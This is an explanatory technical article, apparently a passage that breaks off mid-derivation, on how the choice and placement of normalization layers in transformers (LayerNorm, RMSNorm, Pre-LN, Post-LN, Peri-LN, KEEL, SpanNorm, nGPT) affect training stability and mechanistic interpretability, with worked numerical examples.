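# How Normalization Placement Shapes Transformer Internals and Interpretability

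## Normalization layers and where they sit in a transformer

A normalization layer rescales a vector of numbers inside a neural network to a standard size before the next operation uses it. Most large language models contain dozens of these layers, which hold a tiny share of the model's parameters. Designers include them because they make deep networks train faster and more steadily. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced the version from which today's layers descend. Its experiments mostly used recurrent networks, an older architecture in which activity tends to grow or shrink at every time step until training breaks down.

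Designers still disagree about which normalization formula to use and where in the network to put it. These choices affect both training and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal parts of a trained network produced an output, and how. A normalization layer sits between almost any two parts a researcher would want to connect, and it is nonlinear. Whether a different choice would make models easier to interpret without making them less capable depends partly on the arithmetic of normalization, which is simple enough to do by hand.

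### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first looks up a vector for each token. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every later part of the model adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that the other parts "read" from and "write" to, and that does no processing of its own.

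A transformer layer consists of an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The MLP sublayer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size.

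After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a final softmax converts them to probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

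$$\text{logits} = x_0 W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output})\, W_U$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector. Each term belongs to one component, so a researcher can work out how that component alone affected the score of a particular word. Much of the reverse engineering of transformers depends on this formula. However, it leaves out the normalization just before $W_U$, and including it makes it harder to separate the components' effects.

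### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, the same for every token. Layer normalization computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for each token's vector, whereas the older batch normalization computes them across many training examples. Implementations add a very small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero.

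Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling does the useful work and the mean subtraction does not. They dropped the mean:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

On two English–German test sets, a recurrent translation model with RMSNorm scored 22.4 and 23.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. With LayerNorm, the same model scored 22.6 and 23.6, and each training step took about a third longer. RMSNorm has since become the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it.

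Suppose the input is the vector (3, 1, 1, −1), with the gain set to one and the bias to zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 1, to get (2, 0, 0, −2), then divides by the standard deviation, √2, to give about (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). RMSNorm divides the original vector by its root mean square, √3, to give about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58). Multiplying the input by ten changes neither output. Adding ten to every coordinate of the original vector leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged, but RMSNorm's becomes roughly (1.17, 0.99, 0.99, 0.81), because the shared offset is much larger than the differences between coordinates.

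Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, restate LayerNorm, before its gain and bias, as three geometric steps:

1. Remove the component of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1).
2. Scale what remains to unit length.
3. Multiply by √d.

In the example, the component along (1, 1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing it leaves (2, 0, 0, −2), which is (0.71, 0, 0, −0.71) at unit length, and multiplying by √4 gives the answer above. RMSNorm rescales the vector in the same way but without removing this component first. Both outputs therefore have length 2, and in general every vector has length √d before the gain and bias are applied. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but discards its original length. The gain and bias cannot restore the lost information because they are fixed, while the mean and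 standard deviation differ from token to token.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the residual stream's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and measured the angle between the residual stream and this vector before normalization. In six of the models, the average angle was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, so mean subtraction would remove almost nothing. They conclude that the step is redundant and recommend RMSNorm.

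The conclusion is probably right, though the evidence is uneven. In a LayerNorm model, no sublayer can read anything along (1, 1, …, 1), so training gives the model no reason to write there, and we would expect the stream to be perpendicular to that direction. The two Llama models are stronger evidence because their sublayers could have used that direction, yet their streams still averaged within about half a degree of perpendicular to it. But almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, as Gupta and colleagues point out. The exception is GPT-2 XL, at about 101 degrees, which belongs to a model family that interpretability researchers often study. A random vector in its 1,600 dimensions would typically fall within a degree or two of a right angle, so chance doesn't explain the result. In this model, mean subtraction removes a component about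 a fifth as long as the full vector.

LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result when the input vector has zero mean, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) states formally. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm wherever the LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer. It adjusts the linear layer's weights so that the layer's output has zero mean, which keeps the result unchanged. The same paper cautions that switching to RMSNorm without this adjustment leaves the mean unconstrained, which can make activations vary more from layer to layer.

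### Where the normalization goes

Write $F$ for a sublayer, $x$ for the residual stream before it and $x'$ for the stream after it. "Norm" can be either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The three main placements, in the form that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, give them, are:

| Placement | Update for one sublayer | What the normalization rescales |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | $x' = \text{Norm}(x + F(x))$ | the residual stream itself |
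| Pre-LN | $x' = x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$ | the copy of the stream that the sublayer reads |
| Peri-LN | $x' = x + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | the copy that the sublayer reads, and the output it writes |

The original 2017 transformer used Post-LN, Llama 3 uses Pre-LN, and Google's Gemma 2 uses Peri-LN, also called sandwich normalization. Pre-LN models such as Llama 3 apply one more normalization after the last layer, just before the unembedding. Peri-LN, as Kim and colleagues define it, includes this final normalization and also normalizes the token vectors before the first layer.

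An exaggerated example shows the difference. Suppose the stream holds (3, 1, 1, −1), a sublayer outputs (0, 0, 200, 0), and the normalization is RMSNorm with a gain of one.

- Under Pre-LN the output goes in untouched, and the stream becomes (3, 1, 201, −1).
- Under Post-LN the model adds first and then divides everything by about 100, which leaves roughly (0.03, 0.01, 2.00, −0.01). The large coordinate is back to a moderate size, but the earlier contents have nearly vanished.
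- Under Peri-LN the model first shrinks the output to (0, 0, 2, 0), and the stream becomes (3, 1, 3, −1).

Current models also use two devices that are separate from the three placements. One is QK-norm, which normalizes each query and key inside attention before their dot product, so that the score becomes $\text{Norm}(q)\cdot\text{Norm}(k)/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the size of one head's vectors. QK-norm does not act on the residual stream, and designers can combine it with any placement in the table.

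Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces Norm itself. It computes $\gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number and tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gain of one and no bias, the vector (3, 1, 1, −1) becomes about (0.91, 0.46, 0.46, −0.46). If the third coordinate were 201, its output would rise to 1.00 and the other three would not change, whereas with any version of LayerNorm or RMSNorm they would.

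### Folding, and the division that remains

Most of LayerNorm is harmless to an analyst. In a Pre-LN model the normalized vector goes straight into a linear map, with some weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$. Subtracting the mean is itself a linear map. It amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix $C$ that has $(d-1)/d$ on its diagonal and $-1/d$ everywhere else. The gain is a diagonal matrix $G$. With vectors written as rows,

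$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)\,W + b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\; x\,(C G W) \;+\; (\beta W + b)$$

The matrix $CGW$ and the vector $\beta W + b$ do not depend on the input, so a researcher can compute them once and store them in place of $W$ and $b$. The model then needs no separate steps to subtract the mean or apply the gain and bias. Researchers call this folding, and it does not change the model's output. Ferrando and colleagues use much the same algebra but keep $1/\sigma$ inside the folded matrix, which works only if one treats $\sigma$ as a constant.

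The divisor is a single number per token at each normalization, but it is not constant because it depends on the whole vector. In the Pre-LN stream above, the next sublayer would have read the first coordinate as 1.73 before the large write but reads it as 0.03 afterward, although the coordinate itself has not changed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in general, each component affects almost every component downstream of it through the divisor. A researcher who wants a sparse diagram of which components feed which would therefore, strictly speaking, have to draw nearly all the arrows.

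Batch normalization would not cause this difficulty, because its mean and variance are fixed after training and the operation can be folded into the adjacent weights. Elhage and colleagues suggested training transformers with it for this reason, but batch normalization performs worse than LayerNorm in language models.

In practice, most researchers freeze the scale, meaning they record the divisor from an actual run and treat it as a constant. This describes that run exactly. It also preserves the relative sizes of contributions that pass through the same normalization, because they share one divisor. However, Elhage and colleagues note that paths through different sets of layers have different divisors, which makes their strengths hard to compare. Freezing also fails to show what would have happened if a component had been absent, because the real model would then have divided by a different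 value.

Placement affects how many input-dependent divisions an analyst has to deal with. Pre-LN has one per sublayer, applied to the sublayer's input, and the stream stays a plain sum. Peri-LN adds a second division at the sublayer's output, so the size of the sublayer's contribution is no longer a linear function of what it computed. Post-LN is the worst of the three in this respect because it divides the stream itself after every sublayer. In a twelve-layer model, the output of the first attention sublayer passes through 24 divisions before it reaches the unembedding. Folding is also awkward in Post-LN because the normalized vector continues along the stream as well as entering the next weight matrix.

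### Three methods for tracing an output

Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component raises or lowers a token's logit by multiplying the component's output by that token's column of the unembedding matrix. If the model has a final normalization layer before the unembedding, the researcher first applies it to the component's output, with the scale frozen at its recorded value.

Freezing the normalization divisor can overstate a component's direct effect. Suppose the final stream is (3, 1, 1, −1), one component contributed (2, 0, 0, 0) of it, and the token's logit is the first coordinate after RMSNorm. With the divisor frozen at 1.73, the component gets credit for 2/1.73, or about 1.15. Removing the component changes the stream to (1, 1, 1, −1), whose root mean square is 1, so the logit drops from 1.73 to 1.00. The true direct effect is therefore 0.73, because the smaller divisor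 makes up for part of the loss. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found an average discrepancy of about half the size of the true effect.

To test a component with activation patching, a researcher saves its activation while the model processes one prompt, inserts it into a run on another prompt, and observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If inserting an activation from the first prompt into the second shifts the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", this indicates that the activation carries information about the landmark.

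The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here are English sentences about where something is, so the test will not reveal the parts of the model that deal with English or with places in general. Inserting activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse shows which are necessary to maintain it. Patching does not approximate normalization, because the model recomputes every divisor after the insertion. A large patch can therefore change the scale of everything else at that token in the input to later sublayers, and the measured effect includes this change.

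Attribution patching quickly estimates the effect that activation patching measures. It multiplies the difference between an activation's values in the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, coordinate by coordinate, and sums the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every activation in the model, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each.

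Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), estimated that the method reduces compute about 30,000-fold when testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. It assumes that the model is roughly linear over the range of the patch. Nanda found this assumption decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for the whole residual stream. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make the estimates more accurate, although normalization is a plausible source of error. Stretching a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero, and the estimate misses any part of a patch that points that way.

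### Names for extreme values

The value of 200 in the example was exaggerated for clarity, but trained models do contain numbers like it. In Llama-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues found that residual-stream vectors had an average length of 44 and a maximum of 3,288. The normalization before each attention sublayer reduced the average to 26 and the maximum to 38.

A massive activation is an extreme value, often thousands of times the typical size, in a few coordinates of a few tokens. An outlier coordinate is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are unusually large across many or most tokens. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as a few coordinates much larger than the rest, but comparing many tokens distinguishes them. A massive activation disturbs the normalization divisor at particular tokens, while an outlier coordinate contributes to it at nearly every token.

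An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Sinks are measured by attention weights, not by the size of the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues, for instance, report the proportion of heads in which the first token receives at least 30 percent of the attention.

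## The move from Post-LN to Pre-LN

The original 2017 transformer normalized the residual stream after every sublayer. It translated well, but only when training began with a learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. During warm-up, it rises linearly from near zero to its maximum, usually over a few thousand steps. Many other networks could start training at a high rate and lower it from there.

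In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much a Post-LN transformer's performance depended on learning-rate warm-up. They trained a model with six encoder and six decoder layers to translate German into English, using about 153,000 sentence pairs. It scored about 34 BLEU with 4,000 warm-up steps and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 and 2.77 at 0.001. Earlier work had attributed the need for warm-up to Adam, the usual optimizer, but a model trained with plain gradient descent also failed without warm-up.

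By then, designers had already moved the normalization off the main path. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) used Pre-LN, and GPT-3, PaLM and Llama kept it. (Xiong and colleagues mistakenly list GPT-2 among the Post-LN models.) They explained why the move helped and showed that Pre-LN could do without warm-up. On the translation task, Pre-LN reached about 34 BLEU with no warm-up, and its ninth checkpoint was roughly as good as Post-LN's fifteenth. BERT, Google's text encoder, trained about 40 percent faster as a Pre-LN model, at a learning rate that made the Post-LN version diverge.

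"On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture" (Xiong et al., 2020) explains Post-LN's need for warm-up by looking at gradients, the slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight, before the first training step. The paper proves an upper bound on the gradient in the last MLP sublayer. Under Post-LN the bound doesn't depend on the number of layers, while under Pre-LN it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Measurements were consistent with this. As the model grew from 12 layers to 28, the Post-LN gradient stayed near 1.6 and the Pre-LN gradient fell. Large gradients combined with a high learning rate make the first steps too big, and warm-up keeps those steps small by starting with a low learning rate.

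The proof assumes uniform attention and random inputs, so it describes only the start of training. *GradInit* (2021) trained the original Post-LN architecture without warm-up by improving only the initial weights. At the small scale tested, then, warm-up compensates for the combination of Post-LN and standard initial weights, not for Post-LN alone.

### One division or a chain of them

Number the sublayers from 1 to $N$ and write $f_i$ for the output of the $i$-th. Leave out the gain, the bias and the mean subtraction, so that normalizing means dividing by a number $\sigma$. Under Pre-LN, the final stream is a plain sum, which the model divides once before the unembedding:

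$$\frac{x_N}{\sigma_{\text{final}}} = \frac{x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_N}{\sigma_{\text{final}}}$$

Under Post-LN, each step computes $x_i = (x_{i-1} + f_i)/\sigma_i$. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$x_N = \frac{x_0}{\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_N} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f_i}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_{i+1}\cdots\sigma_N}$$

A Post-LN model rescales every earlier contribution at each later normalization. Suppose that each sublayer's output has the same variance as the stream it joins and is uncorrelated with it. Each addition then doubles the variance, so each normalization divides by $\sqrt{2}$. A contribution shrinks to 1/64 of its size after twelve normalizations, and to 1/4,096 after the 24 in a twelve-layer model. The last sublayer supplies half the variance of the final vector, and the last two supply three quarters. In a Pre-LN model of the same depth with equal contributions,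 the starting vector and the 24 sublayer outputs each supply 4 percent of the variance.

Attribution with frozen scales needs one recorded divisor per token under Pre-LN, but the product of every later divisor under Post-LN. Freezing the scales also predicts the effect of removing a component less accurately under Post-LN. In the idealized Pre-LN model, removing one of the 25 equal terms lowers the final divisor from 5 to about 4.9, which makes the other terms 2 percent larger. In the Post-LN model, removing a sublayer's output lowers the next divisor from $\sqrt{2}$ to 1, which makes everything written earlier 41 percent larger. Freezing the scales leaves out both changes, and the resulting error is about twenty times larger under Post-LN.

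Researchers still have to analyse Post-LN models, including BERT and the Leela chess network studied in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Leela uses DeepNorm, a variant that computes $\text{LayerNorm}(\alpha x + F(x))$, where the constant $\alpha$ gives more weight to the existing contents of the residual stream. Attributions in Leela therefore need a factor of $\alpha/\sigma$ for each later normalization.

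Gradients on the skip path, the route that bypasses the sublayers, shrink in the same way. Xiong and colleagues work out the derivative of LayerNorm as

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \hat{y}^{\top}\hat{y}\right)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the input after mean subtraction, scaled to unit length, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The two brackets remove one direction each and leave the rest alone, so the shrinking comes from $1/\sigma$. A gradient that travels from the loss back to sublayer $i$ along the skip path picks up the product $1/(\sigma_i\cdots\sigma_N)$, the same factor that scales $f_i$ on the way forward. Under Pre-LN, only the final normalization divides the skip-path gradient, so every layer receives a gradient of similar size.

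The assumption that the variance doubles is somewhat pessimistic. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, at initialization, an MLP sublayer adds only half as much variance as the stream already has, because its non-linearity sets about half its internal values to zero. Each MLP normalization then multiplies the gradient by about 0.82. Over twelve layers, the MLP normalizations alone reduce the gradient to about 9 percent of its original size, and the attention normalizations reduce it further.

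Gradients also return through the sublayers, which can offset the loss along the skip path. If a sublayer only multiplied its input by a random matrix that doubled the variance, the gradient through the sublayer would, on average, restore exactly what the normalization removed. The formula alone is therefore not enough to prove that gradients vanish in a real Post-LN model. However, Xiong and colleagues did find that gradients in their translation model grew from the early layers to the late ones under Post-LN and stayed almost level under Pre-LN.

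### A collapse in progress

In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) followed the failure in a 48-layer language model with 180 million parameters. At a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, the Post-LN model trained normally for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, it collapsed around step 2,644, shortly after its 2,000-step warm-up ended.

In a collapsed model, the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical. Wang, Han and colleagues measure this by the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies in their common average, which reaches 1 when all the vectors are the same. Attention raises this share even before training, because each head spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens so far and gives every token roughly the same average. Under Post-LN, this average has the same weight relative to the residual stream in every layer, whereas under Pre-LN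 its relative weight shrinks because the stream grows with depth. When the researchers subtracted the even averaging from the untrained model's attention weights, most of the rise in similarity disappeared. This result supports their explanation better than the fit between their predicted and measured curves, which is visibly imperfect.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency geometrically. It models tokens as particles that move on a sphere and gather into clusters, and treats each normalization scheme as regulating their speed.

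Normalization makes the collapse hard to undo. As the tokens converged, the norm of the residual stream before each normalization grew, so each normalization divided the gradient by a larger number. Wang, Han and colleagues found that backpropagating through a sublayer and its skip connection enlarged the gradient by a factor of less than 2.5. In most layers, the larger divisor outweighed this increase. Within ten training steps, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, leaving them too small to separate the tokens again. The loss then settled near that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

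The researchers acknowledge that their account does not explain why the collapse began at that particular step. Their model is also small. But they measured the two opposing effects together, which the skip-path formula cannot do. The run at a learning rate of 0.0006 was stable, so this Post-LN model could be trained at 48 layers, but the safe range of learning rates was narrow.

### KEEL and SpanNorm

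Pre-LN has a disadvantage that keeps researchers interested in Post-LN. Its residual stream grows with depth, so late sublayers change the stream less than early ones do. Two industrial teams argued in 2026 that this makes poor use of depth, and each put normalization back on the main path in a way that still lets the model train.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, propose a design from ByteDance called KEEL:

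$$x' = \text{Norm}\big(\alpha x + F(\text{Norm}(x))\big), \qquad \alpha = L$$

Here $L$ is the total number of sublayers. Chen and Wei call the connection "Highway-style" after highway networks, an older design in which a learned gate sets how much of a layer's input passes through unchanged. KEEL replaces the gate with a constant. In the idealized setting, the old contents keep a fraction $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$ of their size at each step. After 64 sublayers, about 99 percent remains, compared with one part in four billion under plain Post-LN.

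Chen and Wei raised the learning rate until each 64-sublayer model diverged. Post-LN diverged above 0.0003, Pre-LN above 0.00765 and KEEL above 0.0101. They then trained Pre-LN and KEEL models of increasing depth on 250 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. They count each sublayer as a layer, so their deepest model has 512 transformer layers in the usual sense.

| Sublayers | Pre-LN average | KEEL average |
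|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 |

In a longer run that trained models with 512 sublayers and 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, KEEL averaged 62.5 and Pre-LN 58.7. On GSM-8K, a set of school math problems, KEEL scored 60.9 and Pre-LN 51.0.

Part of this gap comes from the learning rate. In a separate comparison at 512 sublayers, KEEL led by one point when both models trained at 0.0015 and by about three when both trained at 0.006. In the trillion-token run, KEEL trained at 0.0045 and Pre-LN at 0.003, because Pre-LN became unstable at higher rates. Tolerating a higher rate is an advantage, but this run does not show that KEEL uses depth better at equal settings. The models are also unusually narrow for their depth. The 3-billion-parameter model has 1,024 coordinates and 512 sublayers, whereas Llama-3-8B has 4,096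 coordinates and 64 sublayers. Chen and Wei expect smaller gains in wide, shallow models and advise against KEEL when training data is scarce.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpanNorm*, report work at the Chinese company Meituan that changes the route of the skip connection instead of its strength:

$$Y = \text{Norm}(X + \text{Attn}(X)), \qquad X' = \text{Norm}(X + \text{MLP}(Y))$$

The design adds the MLP's output to the layer's original input $X$ instead of the intermediate vector $Y$, so the main path passes through one normalization per layer instead of two. If each normalization divides the gradient by 1.05, the gradient left after 128 layers is about 500 times larger than it would be with two. The gradient still decays exponentially, and the design also depends on how the weights are initialized. Wang, Li and colleagues scale down the variance of each sublayer's output weights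 in proportion to depth. With standard initial weights, their model collapsed at 24 layers.

With the scaled initial weights, a 5-billion-parameter SpanNorm model trained on 200 billion tokens averaged 66.6 percent accuracy, compared with 64.1 for Pre-LN and 64.3 for Peri-LN. With 128 layers, 6.5 billion parameters and 400 billion training tokens, SpanNorm scored 68.4 and Pre-LN 64.4. Plain Post-LN failed to train at either size, even with the same initial weights.

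The two designs would have quite different consequences for attribution, though neither team tested this. In KEEL, the existing stream is so much larger than each new output that the divisor should stay close to $L$ whatever the input. Each step would then be nearly linear, and the final vector would again be close to a plain sum. This holds at initialization, but training can change the gains and the sizes of the outputs, and small variations can add up over hundreds of sublayers.

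SpanNorm makes attribution harder. The attention output enters $Y$, which goes only into the MLP, so no attention head writes directly to the main stream. Direct logit attribution would therefore give every head a score of zero, however much the head affected the output. A researcher would have to trace each head's effect through the non-linear MLP.

### Is the plain residual connection to blame?

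Chen and Wei conclude that Post-LN fails because of the plain residual connection $x + F(x)$, not because of normalization itself. KEEL supports the point about normalization. It normalizes the main path after nearly every sublayer and still trains at depths where Post-LN does not, so normalizing the main path is not enough to cause the failure. But the plain residual connection is not enough either, since Pre-LN also uses it and trains well.

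The failure seems to require both an output as large as the residual stream and normalization of their sum. Adding such a large output makes the sum considerably longer, and normalizing it then shrinks everything that was already in the stream. Pre-LN removes normalization from the main path. KEEL keeps it there but makes each addition relatively small, so normalizing barely rescales the sum. Smaller initial weights have a similar effect at the start of training, which would explain why they were enough for *GradInit*'s translation model. They were not enough for Meituan's 5-billion-parameter Post-LN model. Chen and Wei suggest this is because the weights drift far from their initial values over a long run and the protection wears off.

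KEEL's failed early designs are also evidence against a single cause of Post-LN's problems. A version that only multiplied the existing residual stream by $L$ was less stable than Pre-LN and ended with worse results. It overtook Pre-LN only with a second normalization, at the sublayer's input. KEEL's success therefore depends partly on a feature borrowed from Pre-LN.

### nGPT: keeping every vector on a sphere

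Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, took normalization further than any Post-LN model. In their normalized transformer, the residual stream always has length one, and so do the vectors that make up the weight matrices. Every token's vector is a point on a sphere, and each sublayer proposes another point for it to move towards:

$$h' = \text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha \odot (h_F - h)\big), \qquad h_F = \text{Norm}(F(h))$$

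Here Norm scales a vector to unit length, and $\alpha$ is a learned step size for each coordinate. The normalization is on the main path, as in Post-LN, but the update blends the old and new vectors instead of adding them at full strength. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 everywhere and the new vector is perpendicular to the old one. The blend is 0.9 of the old vector plus 0.1 of the new, with a length of about 0.906. After rescaling, 99.4 percent of the old vector remains. After 24 such steps, about 86 percent remains, compared with 1/4,096 in the idealized Post-LN model. nGPT and KEEL therefore avoid the repeated divisions that shrink the old vector in much the same way.

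In the 2024 experiments, nGPT needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller in a later test at larger scale. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba-2, a recurrent alternative, and uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. The nGPT version reached the same validation loss as the unnormalized version with about half as many training tokens.

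This result is useful but not an independent replication, because both researchers worked on the original nGPT. They also changed the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the way gradients pass through the output layer without testing each change separately, so it is unknown how much of the saving comes from the normalization. They trained an ordinary transformer version with 8 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which at least shows that the design works in a long training run.

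The fixed vector length in nGPT is somewhat useful for analysis because the comparison between a final vector and a token's output vector depends only on the angle between them, before the model applies a learned scale for that token. But nGPT still normalizes each sublayer's output and rescales the stream after every sublayer. An analyst must therefore still account for a chain of input-dependent divisions, although each one is close to constant when the steps are small.

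### Memorization under the two placements

Placement may also affect what a model learns from bad data. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, compared seven Pre-LN and six Post-LN models on three text and three image classification datasets. They replaced 1 percent of the training labels with wrong ones and trained the models until they fit every label, which meant memorizing the wrong ones. They then trained the models again without LayerNorm's learned gain and bias. They call this "LN removal", although the models still subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

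The Post-LN models kept their accuracy on new examples and memorized fewer of the wrong labels, often predicting the true label instead. The Pre-LN models lost accuracy and mostly failed to recover the true labels. In both groups, the gains and biases in the early layers mattered most. Singhal and Kim relate the difference to gradients, which in Pre-LN models were far larger on test examples than on mislabelled ones. In Post-LN models, the two were closer in size.

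These results don't show that Post-LN itself encourages memorization, because the two groups of models differ in more than normalization placement. The six Post-LN models are all text encoders related to BERT, while the Pre-LN models are mostly image models and GPT-style models. A Pre-LN version of RoBERTa, a BERT variant, offers a closer comparison, but it is only one model. The Pre-LN result is also hard to interpret. The gain can be folded into the next weight matrix, so removing it doesn't reduce what the model can compute. The lost accuracy must come from how training proceeds without the gain or from the initial weights.

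## How Peri-LN limits the growth of the residual stream

Under Pre-LN, nothing rescales the residual stream between the first layer and the last, so its norm depends on what the sublayers add. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer on average, which makes it about eight times as large after 48 layers. The stream grows faster in GPT-2 Small, where its standard deviation rises from about 2 to nearly 16 in 12 layers.

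Several GPT-Neo and Pythia models do not follow this pattern, and the norm of their residual stream falls in the late layers. Even in GPT-2 XL, the first token is an exception. Its norm rises sharply in the early layers, levels off, and falls near the end.

A plausible explanation for the growth is that Pre-LN makes information hard to delete. To erase a vector from the stream, a sublayer must write its exact negative, but it reads a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't preserve the vector's original size. It is easier to add a larger vector that outweighs the old contents. The first token is consistent with this explanation. It cannot attend to any other token, so its stream is almost the same in every text, and the model can learn its size in advance and cancel it.

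Much of the growth comes from the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights that determine the size of each head's output grow with depth at about the same rate as the outputs. From layer 30 to layer 43, the MLPs also produce steadily larger outputs when given random vectors of a fixed size. Training creates this pattern. Kim and colleagues found that in a 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, the variance of the residual stream grew linearly with depth at initialization and exponentially later in training.

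As the stream lengthens, later sublayers must write larger vectors to have the same effect. A new vector of length 10, perpendicular to the stream, turns a stream of length 30 by about 18 degrees but a stream of length 240 by only about 2 degrees. Late layers become weak when their outputs grow more slowly than the stream, which exponential growth alone does not imply. To lengthen the stream by 4.5 percent, a layer must write a vector at least 4.5 percent as long as the stream, so the outputs in GPT-2 XL must be growing with it.

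### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this happens in most current models. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, without retraining. Removing an early layer hurt performance badly, while removing a layer after about the 18th often had almost no effect. In BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, removing late layers hurt performance most.

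Another measure is angular distance, the angle between the residual stream vectors at two depths, divided by 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B, this distance fell below 0.2, or 36 degrees, after the 18th layer. In Llama-2-13B, it approached zero across the last third of the network.

BERT differs from the other models in much more than normalization, so Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalization placement, and the contrast remained. The Pre-LN model lost almost no accuracy when they removed most layers after the first, although its accuracy was probably low to begin with. They tested it on ARC-Easy, which has mostly four-option questions, and their larger 250-million-parameter Pre-LN model scored only 40 percent on that test even after fine-tuning.

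Their explanation rests on the derivative of a Pre-LN sublayer:

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial\, \text{Norm}(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial\, \text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

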